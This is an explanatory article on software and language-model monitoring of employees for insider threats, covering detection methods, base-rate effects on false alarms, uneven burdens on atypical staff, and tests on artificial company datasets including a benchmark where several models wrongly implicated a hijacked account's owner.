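# AI monitoring of employees for insider threats: accuracy, effects on staff, and law

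## How software watches staff for insider threats

Insider risk monitoring is the continuous collection and analysis of data about an organisation's staff to find insider threats. An insider threat is a person with authorised access who harms the organisation, on purpose or through carelessness, or whose account someone else has taken over. Vendors call much of the software they sell for this purpose user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA). It learns what normal activity looks like for each user or entity (a server, router or other machine) and scores departures from it. The research firm Gartner coined the term in 2015, according to IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?*

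### Insiders and the harm they do

*Defining Insider Threats*, a page by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, vendors and repair staff as well as employees.

Insider threats usually fall into three kinds. Malicious insiders steal, leak or sabotage, for gain or out of a grievance such as a missed promotion. Careless insiders mean no harm. CISA divides them into negligent people, who know the rules and ignore them, and people who make a mistake, such as mistyping an email address and sending a confidential document to a competitor. The third kind is a compromised account, where an outsider signs in with an employee's stolen credentials. An alert about an account may therefore concern an employee who is the victim of a crime.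 *Chimera* (2025), a paper on simulating insider attacks, calls this outsider a masquerader and the malicious employee a traitor.

A recent case shows why employers worry about malicious insiders. An infrastructure engineer from New Jersey deleted administrators' accounts at the industrial firm that employed him, reset hundreds of passwords and demanded 20 bitcoin to spare the company's servers. He received 32 months in federal prison (Townsend, 2026, *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison*). People in such posts tend to have the access this kind of attack needs, so defences against outsiders do little to stop them. Theft can be harder to detect. Evertiq's *Former SK hynix employee jailed for leaking information to Chinese firm* (2026) describes an employee at the chipmaker's office in China who downloaded documents containing trade secrets from an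 internal server, then printed or photographed them. A server can log the download, but a photograph taken with a private phone leaves no trace in the company's records.

The overall harm insiders do is harder to establish. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) analysed 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* reports that the average annual cost per organisation was $10.3 million from negligence and mistakes, $4.7 million from malice and $4.5 million from stolen credentials. DTEX, a vendor in this market, sponsored the study. Every organisation in the sample had suffered at least one material incident, so the figures don't show how likely an incident is. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) grants that insider threats are few but argues that their trusted position gives them influence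 far beyond their numbers. This argument seems right as far as it goes and is the core of the case for monitoring.

### One download, step by step

Ines, a hypothetical employee, buys components for a company that makes industrial pumps. One Thursday evening, she downloads 340 drawings from a design folder she has never opened before.

The company's systems already record most of this. The sign-in service logs the time and the device, the file server logs each drawing, and a program on her laptop may log what happens to the files afterwards. Monitoring software gathers these records in one place and ties them to her account. It may add personnel records, which IBM notes an employer can use to find people who have given notice or "might be disgruntled".

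A single log line means little, so the software summarizes the lines as numbers called features, such as how many files an employee downloaded, how many folders they opened for the first time, or the hour they last signed in. Researchers often compute features per user-day, meaning one employee's activity on one day.

The software then compares Ines's activity with her own past. Suppose that over three months she downloaded an average of 12 files a day, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of day-to-day spread) of 8. The 340 files she downloaded on Thursday are then (340 − 12) / 8 = 41 standard deviations above her average. Commercial products use more elaborate models and many features at once, but a summary by Splunk, a maker of security software, lists the same basic steps: extract features, establish a baseline, measure the deviation and assign a risk score. An employee who started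 last week has too little history for a reliable baseline.

Comparing employees with their peers fills part of that gap. If four other buyers opened the same drawings this week, a tender is probably under way. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google's internal system makes this comparison. The system represents each document by the people who have opened it before, and each employee by the colleagues with whom they share meetings, code reviews, managers or a cost centre. It ignores the document's contents. A neural network turns both descriptions into lists of numbers and is trained to place the lists close together when people like that employee normally open documents like that one. The distance between the two lists is the anomaly score.

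In the idealised case the resulting ranking follows a quantity that statisticians call lift:

lift = P(action and context together) / (P(action) × P(context))

Here the action is the access to the document and the context is the employee's place in the company. Suppose buyers account for 5% of all file accesses at Ines's firm and pump drawings for 2%. If the two were unrelated, 0.1% of accesses would be buyers opening pump drawings. If the true share is 0.01%, the lift is 0.1, which produces a high anomaly score. The score depends on the mismatch between the employee and the document, so a rarely opened document or an unusual job does not raise it alone. Facade also discards high-scoring events when several people with similar colleagues did similar things at about the same time.

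The software then combines the signals into a risk score that ranks whom to investigate. In IBM's example, a few failed sign-ins produce a low score, while several USB drives together with abnormal downloads produce a higher one. Events at work can matter too, so the same download may count for more if an employee has just resigned. Microsoft offers ready-made policies for departing employees and for people under stress from a demotion or a poor performance review, though it acknowledges in its documentation that "most users don't respond maliciously to these events".

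When an employee's risk score passes a threshold, the software alerts a human analyst. The company either sets the threshold itself or accepts the vendor's default. With a higher threshold, the software flags fewer harmless employees but misses more real threats.

The analyst sees the alert and either dismisses it or opens a case. Microsoft's product shows a pseudonym instead of the employee's name by default. Opening a case gives access to a chart of past activity and copies of the files and emails involved. Nobody asks why Ines wanted the drawings until this stage, and the answer may have to come from her or her manager. CISA advises organisations to build teams for such work from security, legal, personnel and operations staff, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks*. The case can end with a reminder of the rules or be passed to lawyers. Managers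 still decide whether to discipline or dismiss the employee or call the police.

Ines's manager may have asked her to price a tender, she may be taking the drawings to a competitor, or a stranger may have her password. The logs up to the moment of the alert could be identical in all of these cases. Angdembay (2026) writes in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, "An alert is not evidence of misconduct." A high score can also arise because a worker differs from the people on whose data the detector trained, or because some fields in the record are hard to predict. Vendors do not really dispute the general point. Microsoft accepts in *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* that anomalies on their own need not be malicious or even suspicious.

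### Rules, anomaly detection and language models

Ines's alert came from anomaly detection, which looks for statistically unusual events. An older method uses fixed rules, such as sending an alert whenever anyone copies more than 100 files to a USB drive. Anybody can read such a rule and check whether the software applied it correctly, but a thief who knows the limit can copy 99 files without triggering an alert. Kantchelian and colleagues say that well-tuned rules work extremely well against known kinds of attack, but that attackers' methods and a company's own systems change too fast for rules to cover everything.

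Anomaly detection can catch conduct that nobody foresaw, and it does not need examples of past crimes to learn from. Facade trains on activity that its builders presume harmless, and creates examples of unusual activity by pairing one employee's context with another employee's actions. However, the software measures only how unusual conduct is, and unusual conduct may be harmless.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, have several uses in this field, including anomaly detection. Angdembay studied models trained on text describing the activity of workers with no recorded misuse. Each text given to the models covers one user's activity for one day. The anomaly score is the average of −log p over the scored words and symbols, where p is the probability the model gave each one before seeing it. Text that the model predicts badly gets a high score.

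Other language models classify conduct directly. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) describes a method that merges a user's sign-ins, file use, emails and web visits into one timeline and cuts it into overlapping windows of ten events. One model fills in 17 risk indicators for each window, and a second labels the sequence benign or malicious. The method uses sequences because single malicious acts often look harmless.

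Models can also read the messages employees send each other. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested models that search a simulated company's logs and messages, then give a verdict with cited evidence. In the simulation, the disgruntled employee writes passive-aggressive chat messages, while the malicious one writes neutral messages to hide any feeling. This design is plausible, and it implies that tone alone can't show whether an employee is malicious.

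Commercial products already use language models to sort alerts. According to Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk alerts with Security Copilot and AI agents*, the company's triage agent puts alerts into groups such as "needs attention" and "less urgent" and leaves the next step to the analyst. Microsoft lists the number of cases already open on the user among the factors that can affect an alert's priority, so an earlier suspicion, right or wrong, can move a later alert up the queue.

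### Counting right and wrong alerts

Any of these methods can err in two directions. The invented counts below describe one year at a company with 1,000 employees.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real threats | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless employees | 40 | 950 | 990 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population that is a real threat, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of real threats that the system flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real threats, 8 of 48, or about 17%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, 40 of 990, or about 4%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a false positive rate of about 4% even though five out of six flagged employees had done nothing wrong.

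Raising recall often lowers precision; flagging everybody, for example, gives perfect recall but many false alarms. Alghamdi and colleagues point out that GABM, an earlier language-model detector, had perfect recall but low precision on benchmark data. Many papers combine the two measures in the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.28 here.

The false positive rate depends on the unit counted as well as the formula. Suppose the software flagged the 40 harmless employees on just one day each. The company has about 250,000 user-days in a year, so the false positive rate per user-day is only 0.016%, even though the same 40 people are under suspicion.

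Another measure, the AUC or AUROC, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen real threat ranks above a randomly chosen harmless case. Random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Even an AUC of 0.95 would leave about 50 harmless employees at this company, on average, ranked above each real threat.

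The AUC also depends on whose days are compared. In one set of simulated records, Angdembay found that 99.53% of the pairs behind the usual AUC matched a day of misuse with a normal day of some other person. An analyst reviewing Ines's alert wants to know which of her own days stand out. When each person's days were compared only with each other, the detector's AUC was 0.684. Its score partly reflected who the worker was, because it included the model's errors on profile fields such as department and personality. When the score counted only errors on behaviour, the AUC rose to 0.851.

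### Four questions and the evidence on them

The first question about these systems is how often their alerts are right and how many real threats they miss. Researchers can calculate what given error rates imply for a given base rate of threats, but they have to find the rates themselves by other means. With artificial data, they can count every correct alert, false alarm and missed threat because they planted the threats. However, the harmless staff in such data are only as varied as the simulation made them, and Kantchelian and colleagues suspect that this makes detectors look more accurate than they are. Tests with a red team, a group of people who simulate attacks, can use a real company's daily activity as background, but the attackers are acting. Operating records show how many alerts analysts received and how they judged them, but not how many threats were missed, because insiders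 who were never caught are not recorded.

Monitoring might deter theft, or it might make staff resentful and so increase what psychologists call counterproductive work behaviour, which is conduct that harms the employer or colleagues, from slacking to theft. Experiments can test whether monitoring causes these changes. However, most psychological research concerns electronic performance monitoring, the use of technology to observe and record how employees work, and its results may not apply to software designed to detect theft.

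An employee who thinks that software reads her messages may stop complaining about her manager, or hesitate to write to a union or report wrongdoing. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech or action because they think they are watched. Surveys can measure this reluctance, but people who already distrust their employer may be more likely to say they feel it, so a correlation between monitoring and reluctance does not show that monitoring was the cause.

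In *Employees as Risks*, Christl (2024) accepts that organisations must protect themselves against attacks and data loss, partly because the law requires it. But he argues that surveillance widens the gap in power and information between employers and staff, and that employers could turn the tools on organised labour or internal critics. That would be function creep, in which data or tools obtained for one purpose are used for another. His evidence is mainly vendors' documentation, which is good evidence of what a product can do but poor evidence of how often employers use it that way. Documented cases prove that a misuse has happened, but not how often. Statutes and court rulings set out what an employer may collect and what a suspected employee may demand to see, but they don't show whether employers comply.

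## Why rare threats produce many false alarms

Few employees ever steal from their employer, leak its secrets or sabotage its systems. That alone can make most alerts false, even when the software is seldom wrong about any one person. There are so many harmless employees that the small share flagged by mistake can easily outnumber the real threats the software catches.

### From error rates to precision

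Let b be the base rate, R the recall and f the false positive rate, all counted per employee per year. The software then rightly flags bR of the whole workforce and wrongly flags (1 − b)f of it. Precision is the first amount divided by the two together:

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)f)

This is Bayes' theorem. People who ignore b when they judge an alert commit what statisticians call the base-rate fallacy.

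Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 staff are real threats in a given year and recall is 80%. The software flags 8 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless employees, so precision is 8 in 108, or about 7%. To reach 50% precision, the software could flag only 8 harmless employees, a false positive rate of about 0.08%.

Such an alert still carries information. In terms of odds, the theorem becomes:

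odds of a threat after the alert = odds before × R / f

Here R / f is 80, so the alert raises the odds that the employee is a threat from 1:999 to about 1:12. The flagged employee is 74 times as likely to be a threat as a colleague picked at random. That is a fair reason to investigate, although the employee is still probably not a threat.

Perfect recall would raise precision only from 7.4% to 9.1%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 13.8%. The base rate, or the share of employees who are threats, affects precision as much as the false positive rate does, and no employer knows its own. The table gives precision at 80% recall for a staff of 10,000.

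| False positive rate | 100 real threats | 10 real threats | 1 real threat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 14% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 45% | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 89% | 44% | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 89% | 44% |

The column that applies depends largely on what the employer counts as a threat. Employees who email a client list to a private account to work at home are surely more common than thieves. A product that counts both as threats can therefore reach a fairly high precision without being any better at finding thieves.

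A false positive rate of 1% is a reasonable assumption. *AnyThreat* (2018) lists rates from 0.18% to 4.73% for earlier systems, though their builders tested them on data not designed for insider threats. Kantchelian and colleagues say many published rates are around 1%, which they consider unacceptable at Google's scale.

*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) reports a small experiment in which two language models, both since superseded, searched 381 ordinary logs and 4 insider logs. Both models found all four insider logs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also flagged 10.1% of the ordinary logs, so only 9.4% of its flags were correct (its precision). GPT-4o flagged 44.5% of the ordinary logs, and its precision was 2.3%. Bayes' theorem gives the same precisions from the false positive rates. Because insider logs were so rare, a model that called every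 log harmless would have been 99% accurate while missing all four.

Precision measured on one population does not carry over to another. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) used artificial records in which 966 of 76,622 user-days, or 1.26%, were malicious. When a version relied on email alone, 22.5% of the user-days it flagged were malicious. If malicious days were a hundred times rarer, which is still not very rare for a real company, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.3%.

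### Testing the same people every day

The worked example counted each employee once a year, but the software may score them every day. If a harmless employee has a chance f of a false alarm on each day, and the errors on different days are independent, then the chance of at least one false alarm in n days is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a false positive rate of 0.1% per user-day, the software has a 22% chance (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰) of flagging a harmless employee at least once in 250 working days. It would therefore flag about 2,200 of the 9,990 harmless employees. If it also caught 8 real threats, fewer than 1 in 250 of the flagged people would be a threat. To limit false flags to 1% of harmless employees a year, the software could make an error on only one user-day in 25,000.

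Repeated checks also help to catch insiders. If the software spots 30% of malicious days and a thief copies files on five separate days, it has an 83% chance of spotting at least one. But it can wrongly flag each harmless colleague on any of 250 days, far more than the five on which it can catch the thief.

Counting people instead of user-days can greatly change a detector's score. In the *Hybrid* tests, one standard detector had an F1 score of 0.021 when the researchers counted user-days and 0.450 when they counted people, because catching an insider on one malicious day is enough to find that person. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026), a simulation study, reports the share of harmless users who ever receive an intervention, which is probably the most useful number for staff.

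The figure of 22% assumes that false alarms are independent, which is unrealistic because their causes tend to last. *Developing Visualisations to Enhance an Insider Threat Product* (2021) describes a user with 265 alerts in one day, all but one from backing up the same PowerPoint file to the cloud. Outside a period of about a week, this user never had more than two alerts a day. In another week, alerts rose fivefold, and the highest daily counts all came from a system account that kept breaking one rule.

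When errors cluster like this, the software flags fewer people but flags each of them more often. Suppose that all the false alarms in the example, about 2,500 a year, fall on 500 employees whose jobs involve unusual downloads. Those employees would average five alerts each, and nearly all of them would have at least one. An analyst who saw five alerts on one person might treat them as separate pieces of evidence, even though the same error caused all five.

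False alarms are an even bigger problem when a detector judges log records instead of days. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small computer installation with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two attempted intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. A detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With the same false positive rate but 70% recall, 58% of alarms would be real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even with perfect recall.

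Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such systems more than missed intrusions do. In published tests, anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times higher than his requirement allowed, while some systems that looked for known attacks came close to meeting it. Those tests are now more than 25 years old. He acknowledged that his model fits masqueraders less well, because an intruder who uses a stolen account may leave traces in many more than ten records.

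Two attempts a day is also a high rate for insider crime. If the same installation had one insider theft a year, again leaving ten telltale records, a detector that flagged all ten would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 36 million records for half its alarms to be real.

### Screening 10,000 employees for 10 spies

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied the same reasoning to lie detector tests for staff at nuclear weapons laboratories and other federal sites. In its hypothetical example, 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, take a test with an AUC of 0.90, which the Council thought was higher than the polygraph could achieve.

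| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

The council assumed that the scores of spies and of loyal staff form two bell curves of equal width. Under this assumption, an AUC of 0.90 and a recall of exactly 80% give about 1,660 false suspects, which roughly confirms the slightly lower figure in the table. With the stricter threshold, the test classifies 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies.

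The council wrote that its conclusions apply to any test of similar accuracy. This needs a qualification for monitoring software, because two detectors with the same AUC can differ in how many loyal employees they rank among the top suspects. Suppose a detector gives 80% of spies a higher score than any loyal employee and scores the other 20% at random. Its AUC is also 0.90, yet it could catch eight in ten spies without a false alarm. No real detector is likely to do so well, but an employer cannot work out from the AUC alone how many false suspects to expect. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026) therefore uses the area under the precision–recall curve as its main measure, but that measure depends on the base rate in the test data.

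When half the people tested are guilty, as in the council's example of 10,000 criminal suspects, between 83% and 98% of those who fail the same polygraph are guilty, depending on the threshold. For the same reason, an alert from monitoring software is more likely to be right when an employer is investigating a known leak than when it is screening all staff. Suppose 20 employees opened a secret document and one of them leaked it. Before anybody looks at the logs, the odds against each being the leaker are 19 to 1. An alert from the software in the first example, with R / f at 80, raises the probability for a flagged employee to 81%, compared with 7% when the whole staff was screened in advance. The drawback is that the investigation starts only after the document has leaked.

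The absence of an alert can also mislead. In the first example, 2 of the roughly 9,890 employees without an alert are real threats. Having no alert lowers the chance that an employee is a threat from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,000, but that chance was already low. The National Research Council found a widespread belief among counterintelligence officials that passing a polygraph "cleared" a person, and it warned that agencies might relax other precautions as a result. Congress told the Department of Energy to revamp its polygraph programme with the council's report in mind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

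### When a second look helps

All these figures describe a single test, but an alert normally only starts a review. In *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications*, Senator (2009) answered critics mainly by arguing that they assume a one-stage classifier and that no serious security system works that way.

His example starts with 300 million people, 3,000 of them dangerous. A single test with 99.9% accuracy would produce about 100 false positives for every true positive. He then considers testing only a high-risk group, 5% of the population, whose members are ten times likelier to be dangerous, with two independent tests that are 99% and 99.9% accurate. Assuming he means ten times likelier than the average person, both tests would flag about 1,480 dangerous people and 150 harmless ones, so about 91% of those flagged by both would be dangerous.

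This approach helps, but it leaves half of the 3,000 dangerous people untested because they are outside the high-risk group. Senator expects investigators to find many of them through their links to people already identified. That makes sense for terrorist cells, but an employee who photographs trade secrets alone has no accomplices through whom investigators could find them.

The result in his example depends heavily on the checks being independent. Suppose an investigator reviews the company's 8 real and 100 false suspects, confirming 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirming 5% of the false ones. About 7 real threats and 5 harmless employees remain. Precision rises from 7% to 59%, while overall recall drops from 80% to 72%.

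Now suppose that the investigator reads only the activity chart that triggered the alert, finds it odd for the same reason the software did, and wrongly confirms 80% of the false cases. Precision is then about 8%, and about 80 harmless employees have an investigator's finding against them as well as the software's score.

The National Research Council gives the same rule for medical tests and security screening. When each test is given only to people who tested positive on the one before, the false positive rates multiply. The recalls multiply too. This holds only if the tests' errors are independent, and any dependence reduces the gain. The relevant figure is therefore the reviewer's error rate among harmless people whom the software has already flagged. These people have the strangest records, so a low error rate among ordinary staff is weak evidence of how accurately the reviewer will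 judge them.

Checking an alert against new information makes the check less likely to repeat the alert's error. An investigator who studies the chart of Ines's 340 downloads learns little that the software did not already use. Calling her manager to ask about a possible tender draws on a different source, whose errors have different causes. For the same reason, a language model that summarises the original alert adds less than its fluent prose may suggest. Waiting for a second alert does not help if both have the same cause, as happened 264 times to the user with the PowerPoint file.

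Reviewers can also copy each other's mistakes. The council argued that polygraph examiners who saw earlier verdicts would agree more often but probably judge less accurately. INSA, a US industry association, accepts in its announcement *New Paper Addresses Bias and Insider Threat Programs* (2022) that the personal biases of programme staff can affect their analyses. Hiding the risk score from a second reviewer until they have reached a view would be an easy precaution.

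The same logic applies to combining several detectors before anybody sees an alert. In tests on artificial data, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports that behavioural baselines found 89% of insiders but produced 291 false positives a day. Combining them with other signals reduced false positives to between 1.5 and 5 a day, but the system then found half of the insiders. The combined system is probably better for most security teams, though not for one that is looking for a single saboteur.

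The results of investigating an alert can also be hard to interpret. At the Department of Energy, as the council understood it, further investigation almost always cleared employees who had failed a polygraph, unless they had confessed. This could mean that investigators were correcting false alarms, or that they were unable to recognise a spy.

The council advised using a failed test only as a trigger for detailed investigation, never as the basis for action against an employee. This protects people from the worst result of a false alarm, but not from being investigated. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the security team's dilemma, in which acting on every signal is costly but ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

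### Who receives the false alarms

Employees who differ from their colleagues because they work nights, care for children, travel or started last month probably get more than their share of false alarms from anomaly detection.

A small difference in work schedules can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose most employees last sign in at 6 p.m. on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, and the software flags anyone who signs in after 9 p.m. If the times follow a bell curve, it flags a typical employee on about 0.13% of days. Parents who log on again after their children's bedtime might average 8 p.m., with the same spread. The software would flag them on 16% of days, more than a hundred times as often, though they are no more likely to steal.

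Comparing these parents and permanent night workers with their own past behavior would solve the problem. It helps less with people whose pattern has just changed, such as an employee back from parental leave or on a first trip abroad. New hires open almost every folder for the first time, so they have to be compared with peers, which isn't possible for the only night-shift engineer at a site.

Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, used simulated data to test how group size affects false alarms. They created two groups of 1,000 with equal shares of true outliers, then removed members of one group at random. Isolation forest, which scores a record by how few random cuts separate it from the others, wrongly flagged members of the smaller group more often. So did an autoencoder, which learns to compress typical records and gives high scores to those it reconstructs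 badly. A small group contributes little to the autoencoder's training, so the autoencoder learns that group's patterns poorly.

A third method, local outlier factor, produced more false alarms for the larger group instead. It compares how densely other records cluster around a record with how densely they cluster around its nearest neighbours, so a sparse group does not stand out in the same way. Which group gets more false alarms therefore depends on the algorithm as well as on group size.

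The researchers also made one group's measurements more variable. When the true outliers were scattered, all the methods they tested wrongly flagged more members of that group. This may be the closest parallel to carers and others with irregular days, but the data were abstract numbers, not staff records.

*FairOD* (2020) argues more broadly that detectors built to find statistical minorities tend to flag social minorities too. It also warns of a feedback loop, in which closer scrutiny of a group turns up more outliers there and so appears to justify the scrutiny. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) found a related pattern in face images. Many of the outliers were African Americans, who made up less than 15% of the data.

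None of these studies measured false alarms in a working insider risk product. The closest source is TechRadar's *How bias can undermine insider threat monitoring*, in which Chris Denbigh-White, security chief at the vendor Next DLP, warns that flexible hours and sign-ins from several countries can trigger mistaken alerts, but gives no figures. The claim that night workers, carers, new hires and travellers get more false alarms is therefore an inference from how the detectors work, and the result for local outlier factor is a reason not to assume that it holds for every product.

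An employer could test whether false alarms fall unevenly on staff by comparing how often analysts dismiss alerts on harmless employees in different shifts, roles and lengths of service. Correcting an imbalance may be harder. In simulations by Ding and colleagues, a method trained to flag two groups at equal rates performed well when one group was small. But the builder must know who belongs to each group, so an employer who wanted to protect carers this way, for example, would first have to record who they are.

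## Tests on artificial company data

Researchers need records in which every threat is already labelled to measure a detector's recall and false positive rate. Companies rarely release such records because the logs contain private messages and trade secrets, and labelling them is slow and expensive, according to the February 2026 version of *Chimera*.

The public datasets of real people's computer activity all have flaws. LANL 2017 holds 58 days of sign-ins and network traffic, but nobody labelled any attacks in it. TWOS recorded university students in a five-day contest between attackers and defenders. The students were active round the clock, unlike most office staff.

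Many researchers create data for an invented company and add the threats themselves. How well the resulting error rates apply to a real company depends mostly on how realistic the invented harmless employees are.

### The CERT dataset

The most widely used artificial company data comes from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, in several releases of different sizes. Release 5.2 covers 2,000 simulated employees over 18 months and has about 80 million log entries, including sign-ins, file use, emails, web visits and removable drive use. Ninety-nine of the employees each carry out one of four schemes: a data leak, two variants of intellectual property theft, and sabotage of computer systems.

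Software generated all of the CERT data. Its makers set the rules for ordinary behaviour and the attack scenarios by hand, and *Chimera* describes the resulting behaviour as rule-based and repetitive. They put effort into the network of connections between people and systems but filled the messages with more or less random text. One sample email strings together sentences about the plot and music of the ballet *Sylvia*. Five security experts rated the realism of 100 log entries from each of several datasets from 1 to 5. CERT averaged 1.78 and TWOS 4.25. The experts rated only single entries, though, and CERT's pattern of working hours looks more normal than that of TWOS.

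Kong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DMFI*, trained one language model on the content of emails and web pages and another on summaries of what each user did, when and on which device. They present the system as an effective solution for "real-world insider threat detection", but they tested it only on two CERT releases. The emails in those releases are meaningless, so the tests can hardly show whether the first model would understand the emails of a real workforce.

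False alarms depend more on how regular the harmless employees' behavior is. Suppose that each of 1,000 employees downloads 12 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 8, and that the software flags any day with more than 44 downloads, which is four standard deviations above the average. If a generator draws the daily counts from a bell curve, the software flags about 8 of the year's 250,000 harmless user-days. Now suppose that on one day in 200 an employee has a tender, an audit or a handover that pushes downloads above 44. The software then raises about 1,250 false alarms a year, while its recall stays the same. Tests on data from a generator that leaves out such events would miss nearly all of these false alarms. Google's researchers made a similar criticism of CERT when they tested their own system.

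Scores on CERT are also hard to compare. Flynt cites an F1 score of 0.894, from a language model trained for the task, as the strongest result he knows of on release 6.2. *Chimera* reports scores between 0.907 and 0.955 for four older detectors on the same release. Differences in how researchers sample the data and what they count as one case can probably explain the gap, but a buyer who saw only the scores would rank the detectors wrongly.

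### A harder simulation

*Chimera* uses language models instead of fixed rules to simulate staff. Each simulated employee has a job, a personality type and working habits, along with a browser, a terminal and files. The employees hold meetings, plan their days and change their plans after talking to colleagues. Attackers fit their thefts and sabotage around ordinary work. The researchers simulated a month at a game developer, an investment firm and a medical institution, each with 20 people. The dataset, ChimeraLog, contains 15 kinds of attack modelled on real cases. The same five experts gave it 4.20 for realism.

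Existing detectors did worse on ChimeraLog than on CERT. The abstract of the original August 2025 version of *Chimera* reports an average F1 of 0.99 on CERT and 0.83 on ChimeraLog. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high. The paper's results table does not match the abstract. The four detectors' scores in the table average 0.93 on CERT and 0.76 on ChimeraLog, a drop of about the same size. Average precision in the table fell from 0.92 to 0.75, which means that the share of flags that were wrong rose from 8% to 25%.

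The fall may come partly from better-hidden attacks and partly from more varied behaviour among harmless staff, and the comparison cannot separate the two. Another experiment suggests that the varied behaviour contributed. When the researchers trained detectors on CERT and tested them on ChimeraLog, three of the four had 100% recall, and their precision and accuracy were both 30%. A detector gets these scores if it flags every case and 30% of the cases are malicious. The three detectors had learned from CERT's uniform employees and apparently treated everyone at a company with more varied staff as a threat. Differences in how the two simulations record events could have had the same effect.

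ChimeraLog is also artificial, and its simulated employees have their own oddities. Those played by one model, DeepSeek V3, worked until 10:47 p.m. on average because they got stuck in loops of refining documents. This fault in the simulation would teach a detector trained on their activity that late work is normal.

The evidence that ChimeraLog is more varied than CERT also has a weak spot. The researchers measured how far each dataset shrinks when compressed, since repetitive logs shrink more. ChimeraLog scored 77.9%, CERT 41.2% and TWOS 21.6%, and the paper treats a higher score as a sign of more varied behaviour. But the formula it prints is:

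score = 1 − compressed size / original size

The formula gives higher values for more repetitive logs. If the figures are taken literally, ChimeraLog is the most repetitive of the three and the real students' logs are the most varied. Either the formula or the interpretation must be wrong.

### Ten language models, one invented company

When language models write all of a company's records, the records may also contradict each other. A chat message might give 3 a.m. as the time of a system failure, while a repair ticket gives 9 a.m. Flynt avoids this in OrgForge-IT (March 2026) by having an ordinary program decide every fact and using language models only to word the messages.

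The simulation lasts 51 days and produces 2,904 records for the detectors, of which 106 belong to a threat. The threats come from three employees. Jordan carelessly leaves a password or access key in a description of computer code. Tasha, who is disgruntled, looks through other departments' work tickets and signs in at odd hours. Jax, who is malicious, copies files in bulk, packs them into an archive and moves it out over three days. He also tricks a colleague, Chris, into giving him access to Chris's account.

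Flynt gave ten language models the same job in three stages:

1. The model reads records from a clean period, before the threats begin, and flags anybody who looks anomalous. Every flag is a false alarm.
2. The model reads the later records seven days at a time and escalates employees who show at least two warning signs. A separate scan looks for exposed passwords.
3. For each escalated employee, the model reads the full history and gives a verdict of innocent, suspicious or likely threat, with evidence.

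All ten models caught both Tasha and Jax. They differed in how they treated the innocent.

| Model | Innocent staff flagged in the clean period | Verdict on Chris |
|---|---:|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Devstral 2 | 1 of 48 (2.1%) | Innocent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5, Mistral Large | 1 of 48 (2.1%) | Suspicious or likely threat |
| Qwen3-Coder | 2.3% | Suspicious or likely threat |
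| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 of 48 (6.3%) | Suspicious or likely threat |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39 of 48 (81.3%) | Suspicious or likely threat |

Seventeen minutes after Jax phoned Chris, somebody signed in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar Mac on a home internet connection, using a different kind of security code from his usual one. Chris was working normally that day on his own devices. Opus and Devstral attributed the strange session to another person. The other eight models connected the phone call to the sign-in but still returned a verdict against Chris. Sonnet did so although its output included the fact that all his other sign-ins that day came from his known device on the company network. DeepSeek labelled him both a victim of social engineering and suspicious in the same verdict.

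Part of this result comes from the scoring, because Flynt counts "suspicious" as an accusation, and a security team does need to look at a hijacked account. But GLM-5 and Mistral Large classed Chris as a likely threat, and an employer who acted on that could suspend Chris, the victim, while the attacker kept working.

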